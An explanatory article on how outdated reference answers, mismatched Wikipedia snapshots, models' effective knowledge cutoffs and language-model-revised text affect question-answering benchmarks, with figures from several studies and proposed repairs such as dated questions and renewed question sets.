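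Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer 4.4 percentage points more often than the reference answer. With the passage, it gave the current answer 14.9 points less often than the reference answer. If all its responses were a plain yes or no, these differences mean that it gave the current answer to about 57% of the questions where the two answers differ without the passage, and to about 25% with it.

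Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages cause models to revert to obsolete answers. This is probably true for many of the questions, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because the correct answer in a reading test is the one the passage supports. The researchers also treated the web search as correct, so when the search found a wrong answer and the passage led the model to the right one, they counted that as a step backwards.

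The result should still concern anyone who builds a system with retrieval, because an old document can lead a model to give an outdated answer when it would have given the current one from memory.

### Documents and questions from different years

A similar mismatch arises when a system searches a Wikipedia snapshot that is older or newer than the questions. Researchers commonly pair Natural Questions with a snapshot from 20 December 2018, which is close to the date of the questions but not identical. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a question about which team the American footballer Robert Griffin III plays for. The reference answer is that he is a free agent, but in the snapshot he plays for the Baltimore Ravens, so a system that reads the right article correctly is marked wrong.

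An article's wording can change as well as its facts. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) cites a SQuAD question about Kenya's rank on the CPI scale, and the answer came from one version of the article on Kenya. If an editor rewrites or deletes the sentence containing the answer, a system that searches a later version may no longer find the expected words. A snapshot can also be too old to contain the answer, as when a system uses a 2017 copy of Wikipedia for a question about a television show broadcast in 2018.

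*Atlas* (2022) measured the effect on scores by training and testing a language model on Natural Questions with five snapshots of Wikipedia. The model, also called Atlas, searches a collection of documents before it answers.

| Wikipedia snapshot | Score on Natural Questions |
| --- | --- |
| December 2017 | 63.2 |
| December 2018 | 64.0 |
| August 2019 | 62.4 |
| December 2020 | 61.1 |
| December 2021 | 59.6 |

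The score was highest with the snapshot closest to the date of the questions. With documents three years newer, it fell by 4.4 points. A version of Atlas trained on only 64 examples lost 3.8 points over the same period. Someone comparing two search systems on this test could easily prefer the one with older documents.

Some of the drop may come from rewording and deletions rather than changed facts. A second experiment in the same paper isolates the changed facts by using 806 questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal, then Everton). After Atlas was trained on the 2017 answers, 57.7% of its replies matched those answers when it searched a 2017 snapshot. When its developers swapped in a 2020 snapshot without retraining it, 53.1% of its replies matched the 2020 answers, but only 10.2% of the same replies matched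 the 2017 ones.

Newer documents don't always produce newer answers, though. Zhang and Choi took a retrieval system trained on Natural Questions and replaced its 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021. On questions whose answers had changed since 2018, accuracy rose only from 7.2% to 11.5%, compared with 26.6% on time-sensitive questions whose answers had stayed the same. The new answer appeared in the top 50 passages for 60% of the changed questions, so the system often retrieved it but failed to select it. Further training on newer answers raised accuracy to 17.2%.

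The two studies are compatible. Atlas was a much larger and more accurate system, and its changed-fact questions all followed a few simple templates, while Zhang and Choi used real search queries. Current models read text better than either system did, so they would probably follow a new snapshot more closely and therefore lose more points when the reference answers are old.

One fix is to add the pages originally used to answer the questions to the snapshot, as *The Power of Noise* (2024) did for Natural Questions. This ensures that the collection contains the expected answers, but it can also leave two versions of the same article there, one of them outdated. Taking both questions and documents from a single new snapshot avoids this duplication.

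### Why stated cutoffs can mislead

The model's own date is the least certain of the four. Developers usually state a single cutoff, but much of the training data may be far older.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, proposed a way to find a model's "effective cutoff", the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. For about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, they collected monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, as it does with text it has seen many times. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

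For models trained on a collection called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia snapshot in the data. For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a snapshot from March 2023, it gave mid-2019.

Because the training data for these models was public, the team could look for the cause. They searched RedPajama's data for text resembling Wikipedia articles and found that more than 80% of the matching documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a web archive whose newer releases still contain many old pages. Software that removes duplicates had missed many of these copies because they differed slightly. Even a model whose developers had excluded wikipedia.org best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

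The Pile's developers included their Wikipedia snapshot three times, so it outweighed the older copies. When Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested models trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats, the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date. This is good evidence that the number of copies from each period determines the effective cutoff.

However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, most of which stays the same when an official leaves office. A model whose perplexity is lowest on the 2019 version of a page has an effective cutoff of 2019, but it can still correctly name the official who took over in 2022.

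Later work supports this caution. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the perplexity method to five newer models and combined the results with those for eight of the original models. On average, the method's dates were 2.71 years away from the end of the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave May 2019, although the data ran to December 2023. Verb tense gave closer dates. Given the words "In 2015 there", a model tends to continue with "was", and for later years it switches to "is" or "will". The year of the switch was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

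The Stanford team treats the 2.71 years as error in the perplexity method, while *Dated Data* treats such gaps as evidence of what models have learned. Both can be right, because the date of the newest text in a training set can differ from the typical date of its Wikipedia articles. For a test made from Wikipedia, the date of the articles may matter more.

### Asking models about dated events

A more direct approach is to ask about events from different months and see when the answers get worse. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used software to find sudden drops in the scores.

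Some models' scores began to drop at their stated cutoff dates. xAI's Grok-4, for example, had a stated cutoff of November 2024, and its scores began to drop that month. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B began to score lower in September 2023, although its stated cutoff was in mid-2024.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and in December 2024, shortly before its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it mainly on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material. At the first drop, the average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, while the share of questions the model declined rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If a refusal scores zero, the average for the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods, so the model declined more questions about 2023 and 2024 but answered the rest about as accurately as before. On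 a test that counts refusals as errors, the extra refusals would look the same as outdated knowledge.

Li and colleagues have the most recent figures. Their *FinCutBench* has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. For each model, they look for the first month in which accuracy falls to the lower level seen in later months.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
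| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The two OpenAI models had some knowledge from after their stated cutoffs. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain, because the date ranged from March to June when Li and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of the questions. The low level also begins after knowledge has run out, so a gap of a month is expected. All the questions are about finance, and the dates could differ for officeholders or sport.

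*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models can know about events from a few months after their stated knowledge cutoff. It recommends using a model's release date as a safe upper limit on how recent its knowledge is, except that developers can later add newer facts through the hidden instructions the model receives with each conversation.

A model's knowledge usually declines gradually before it ends. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on the financial questions began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. Questions about officeholders may well show a similar pattern, because a mayor who took office two months before the cutoff appears in far fewer documents than a predecessor who served for ten years. If a model names the predecessor, we can't tell from the stated cutoff alone whether it failed to recall the new mayor or its training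 data barely mentioned them.

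## Question sets renewed from newer snapshots

Jiang and colleagues found outdated reference answers in all five tests they examined. To avoid this, test-makers can put a date in each question, use only facts that are unlikely to change, or write new questions from a newer copy of Wikipedia or Wikidata.

| Repair | Example item | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a date in the question | Since July 2025, which province-level unit has contained the area of Bình Dương, Vietnam? (Ho Chi Minh City) | Plain questions about the present, which is how people usually ask |
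| Keep only lasting facts | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? (Michio Sugeno) | Current officeholders, records, prices and most other news |
| Write new questions from a newer snapshot | In which country will the ICLR 2026 conference be held? (Brazil) | One fixed list of questions for comparing old and new models |

### Dates and models that answer from the old map

A date in the question keeps the reference answer correct, and it can also change how a model answers. Phan and Nguyen (2026) found this in *ViAdminShift*, using questions about a single large reform. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. Official tables give the successor of every old unit, so the reference answers aren't a matter of opinion. The few units the reform left unchanged serve as a control.

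At least 20 of the 67 models in the study had learned about the reform, but 14 of these gave only the new province at most 11% of the time when asked a plain question about an old address. Adding only a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. On an undated test, these models' outdated answers would look like missing knowledge, even though they had learned the new provinces.

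Where the date appears also matters. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, researchers put the current date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the conversation. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province for at least 68% of the addresses. Most models did better when the same date was in the question.

Telling a model the date can't give it a fact it never learned. *When Facts Change*, by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, tested models on facts that had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. According to Phan and Nguyen, telling the models the date and their cutoff brought mostly small gains on these facts.

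### EvoWiki: stable, evolved and uncharted facts

The second repair, keeping only lasting facts, is the one OpenAI chose for SimpleQA. It is cheap and it works, but it removes the questions on which models do worst. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *EvoWiki*, measured the difference by sorting facts according to whether they had changed:

1. They took copies of English Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024.
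2. Software called a fact stable if it was the same in all three copies, evolved if it was present in 2021 and changed later, and uncharted if it appeared only in the May 2024 copy.
3. The software kept a fact only if Wikipedia's text agreed. A stable fact had to appear in all three versions of the page, and a new value only in versions from after the change.
4. Templates turned the facts into questions, and GPT-4o-mini made the wording more natural. Some questions combine two or three facts.

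The 10,264 questions (3,819 stable, 3,491 evolved and 2,954 uncharted) all start from facts about people. The table gives the percentage of single-fact questions that two small open models answered correctly.

| Model and setting | Stable | Evolved | Evolved, if old answers also count | Uncharted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 31.6 | 7.0 | 24.6 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B, from memory | 29.8 | 5.8 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
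| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 77.9 | 49.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given the right sentence | 86.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Answering from memory, Llama scored about 25 points lower on facts that had changed than on stable ones. It gave an outdated answer to about 18% of the questions about changed facts, more than twice as often as it gave the current one.

Fame doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the evolved questions are about people whose pages get more views on average (42,808 against 16,306). The knowledge cutoff can't fully explain it either. A fact counts as evolved if it changed after September 2021, and Llama's training data ran to December 2023, so the data could have included many of the new values. This fits the evidence from *Dated Data* that old copies of Wikipedia can outnumber new ones in training data.

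The labels are less reliable than they look. Tang and colleagues give their human reviewers an example question about Ashley Neal's occupation, with "driving instructor and YouTuber" as the current answer and "footballer" as the outdated one. But Neal was born in 1974, so he was 46 at the time of the first snapshot and had almost certainly stopped playing long before. The new answer probably reflects an edit to his database entry rather than a change of job.

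The uncharted facts have the same problem. Llama answered 11% of them correctly from memory, although they were supposed to have appeared after its training data ended. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people also add old facts to Wikidata. *Carpe Diem* (2023), which made questions from monthly changes to Wikipedia, had noted that these changes mix recent news with additions and corrections to older information.

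### WikiDYK: "Did you know" facts

*Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" feature, for which editors choose about ten facts a day from new or greatly expanded articles. Its test, WikiDYK, has 12,290 facts from January 2022 to April 2025 and 77,180 questions written by language models. One question is which song's chorus Kanye West first wrote from a woman's point of view (the answer is "Gold Digger").

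Without extra training or retrieval, the best model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 1.9% of the basic questions right, but it got 58.5% right on questions about other people and things mentioned in the same facts, such as West. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the near-zero scores that the facts are new to the models.

Their own appendix suggests instead that these facts are hard mainly because they are obscure. They also tested Llama on "Did you know" facts from 2004 to 2009, which had been on Wikipedia for more than a decade when the model was trained. It got 12.0% of the 2004 questions right, and the score fell every year, to 3.8% for 2009. "Gold Digger" also dates from this period, having come out in 2005.

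The yearly decline is to be expected in a growing encyclopedia. In 2004, many well-known subjects still lacked a good article, but the subjects left for new articles now are mostly obscure. A set built from the newest articles may therefore be harder than an older set, even for a model trained on all those articles.

WikiDYK mainly tests whether further training can teach a model new facts. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on each fact 1,000 times. The best of the models that predict the next word, as most chatbots do, scored 19% on the basic questions. Flan-T5, an older kind of model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, scored 46% with only 770 million parameters. The researchers didn't train the two kinds from scratch on the same data, so Flan-T5's design may not fully explain its lead.

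Next-word training on the new facts also lowered Llama 2 7B's score on the questions about better-known subjects from 51% to 26%.

### Comparing one edition with another

When a test has several editions, a model may score lower on the newest because it lacks recent knowledge or just because the questions are harder. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) shows how difficult it is to tell which. Its software turns the differences between two Wikidata snapshots into questions. It produced 300 questions from changes in late 2021 and 300 from changes between May and August 2025.

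| Qwen2.5-14B | 2021 edition | 2025 edition | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From memory | 20.9 | 7.0 | 13.9 |
| With retrieval | 52.8 | 26.6 | 26.2 |

With retrieval, the gap almost doubled, whereas it should have mostly closed if the 2025 facts were hard only because the model hadn't seen them in training. *LiveSearchBench* suggests that the editions may differ in difficulty by chance, and that new facts often concern rare subjects with little coverage on the web. Either way, the 2025 score doesn't measure only the model's lack of recent knowledge.

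*OKBench* (2025), which makes new questions from the daily news, gives every edition a unique signature so that researchers can state which one they used. Some editions may still be harder than others, so the safest comparison is to run all the models on the same edition. That means paying to test the old models again, if they are still available.

Test-makers can also include unchanged facts in each edition, as EvoWiki and ViAdminShift do. If a model does worse on the changed facts but not on the unchanged ones, outdated knowledge is a more likely cause than a harder edition. For this comparison to work well, the two groups of facts need to be similar in kind and about equally obscure.

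### Checking the new questions

Software can now write far more questions than anyone can check. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 500,000 question-answer pairs made from edits to Wikidata, using a system that can keep adding more. Automatic checks like those in *LiveSearchBench* can confirm that Wikidata has exactly one answer to a question, but not that the answer is true.

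For EvoWiki, four researchers reviewed 180 questions. On single-fact questions, they rated the accuracy of the reference answers at an average of 97.9 out of 100 for stable facts and 91.7 for uncharted ones, and they blamed the errors mostly on Wikidata. The difference is tentative because each of these groups had only 20 questions, but it is plausible, since fewer editors would have had time to correct a new entry.

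New answers soon go out of date as well. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected questions whose answers change quickly from three existing sets that don't depend on Wikipedia, and checked the reference answers by hand. Of the errors they found, 76% arose because the true answer had changed, and another 10% because the source page no longer supported the reference answer.

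Hu and colleagues tested more capable models than the other studies of renewed questions:

| Model | From memory | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

The percentages imply a set of only 144 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. All three companies have also released stronger models since. When the two best models used search, their most common problem was being misled by pages that contradicted the correct evidence, often when they already had all the evidence they needed. A model can therefore lose points on a fully up-to-date test because old pages are still online.

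### The same rules for new articles

Renewing a test does little to broaden its coverage. Wikipedia still applies the same rules on verifiability and notability, so the fishing practice from the river village would still be missing unless someone had published an account of it in the meantime.

The software that generates the questions often narrows the choice of facts further. *EvoWiki* uses only facts found both in Wikidata and on a Wikipedia page. *LiveSearchBench* drops subjects whose entries are incomplete, which probably removes many known only locally.

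Automatic generation can also produce clusters like SimpleQA's Colombian municipalities, even without a single contributor behind them. Phan and Nguyen cite an Indonesian team that generated questions from Wikidata and found that a disproportionate number were about administrative units. The team attributed this to short articles about districts, which bots had probably created.

The mix of subjects can still shift somewhat. Women make up a larger share of English Wikipedia's new biographies than of its existing ones, so a set drawn only from new biographies would probably include more women. WikiDYK changes the kind of question by using facts that Wikipedia's editors picked to surprise readers. One is that Washington State Route 304 was accidentally left out of the state highway system for two years, which is more entertaining than a founding date but still a fact about an official register.

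### Text written by language models

A problem with newer snapshots, unlike the 2018 ones, is that language models wrote or revised some of the text. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated how much by counting words. They had GPT-4o-mini revise the openings of some of Wikipedia's best articles and noted which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally", and which became less common. They then looked for the same changes in yearly snapshots of eight subject categories, each with 31,000 to 55,000 articles.

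For a single word, the estimate would be:

share of text affected = (actual change in the word's frequency) ÷ (change if GPT-4o-mini had revised everything)

If revision makes a word 50% more common, and the word has become 0.5% more common on Wikipedia, the estimated share of revised text is 1%. Huang and colleagues combined many words, used 2018 to 2020 as the baseline, and subtracted the trend already under way before 2023. They estimated a share of about 1% in certain categories.

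The estimate means that the vocabulary had shifted as much as if GPT-4o-mini had revised about 1% of the text, not that chatbots wrote one article in a hundred. Part of the shift could come from people who have picked up the same words, and the estimate changed with the choice of words and articles. It is also an average over mostly old articles, so the share in new articles, which renewed tests rely on, could be much higher. The latest snapshot in the study is from January 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about Wikipedia at the end of 2026.

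To see how such text could affect a test, Huang and colleagues altered Flores, a translation test made of sentences from English Wikipedia and their translations into other languages. They replaced the reference translations in 11 languages with GPT-4o-mini's and rescored three translation systems. Most scores rose. In French, Facebook's system went from 87.0 to 96.8, overtaking Helsinki-NLP's, which went from 88.4 to 89.4.

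The experiment shows that machine-written reference answers can favour one system over another, but it is weak evidence about Wikipedia. Only the English sentences in Flores come from Wikipedia, and the experiment did not change them. It also replaced every translation. If the effect is proportional to the share replaced, replacing only 1% would raise the Facebook system's French score by about 0.1 points.

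For tests of factual knowledge, lost or garbled details matter more than style. In another experiment, language models rewrote articles from Wikinews, Wikipedia's sister site for news, and GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions using either the original or a rewritten article. It got about 96% right with the originals and almost as many with its own rewrites. With rewrites by Gemini 1.5 Flash, it got 87% to 89%, depending on the year of the news. With rewrites by the newer Gemini 3, it got 90% to 94%.

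In one case, the original article reported that France's president had questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect Kharkiv. The rewritten version mentioned France and the United Kingdom together and dropped the word "questioned", and a model relying on it could name the United Kingdom instead of France. A script that took its reference answer from the rewritten article could make the same mistake, and the test would then mark the correct answer wrong.
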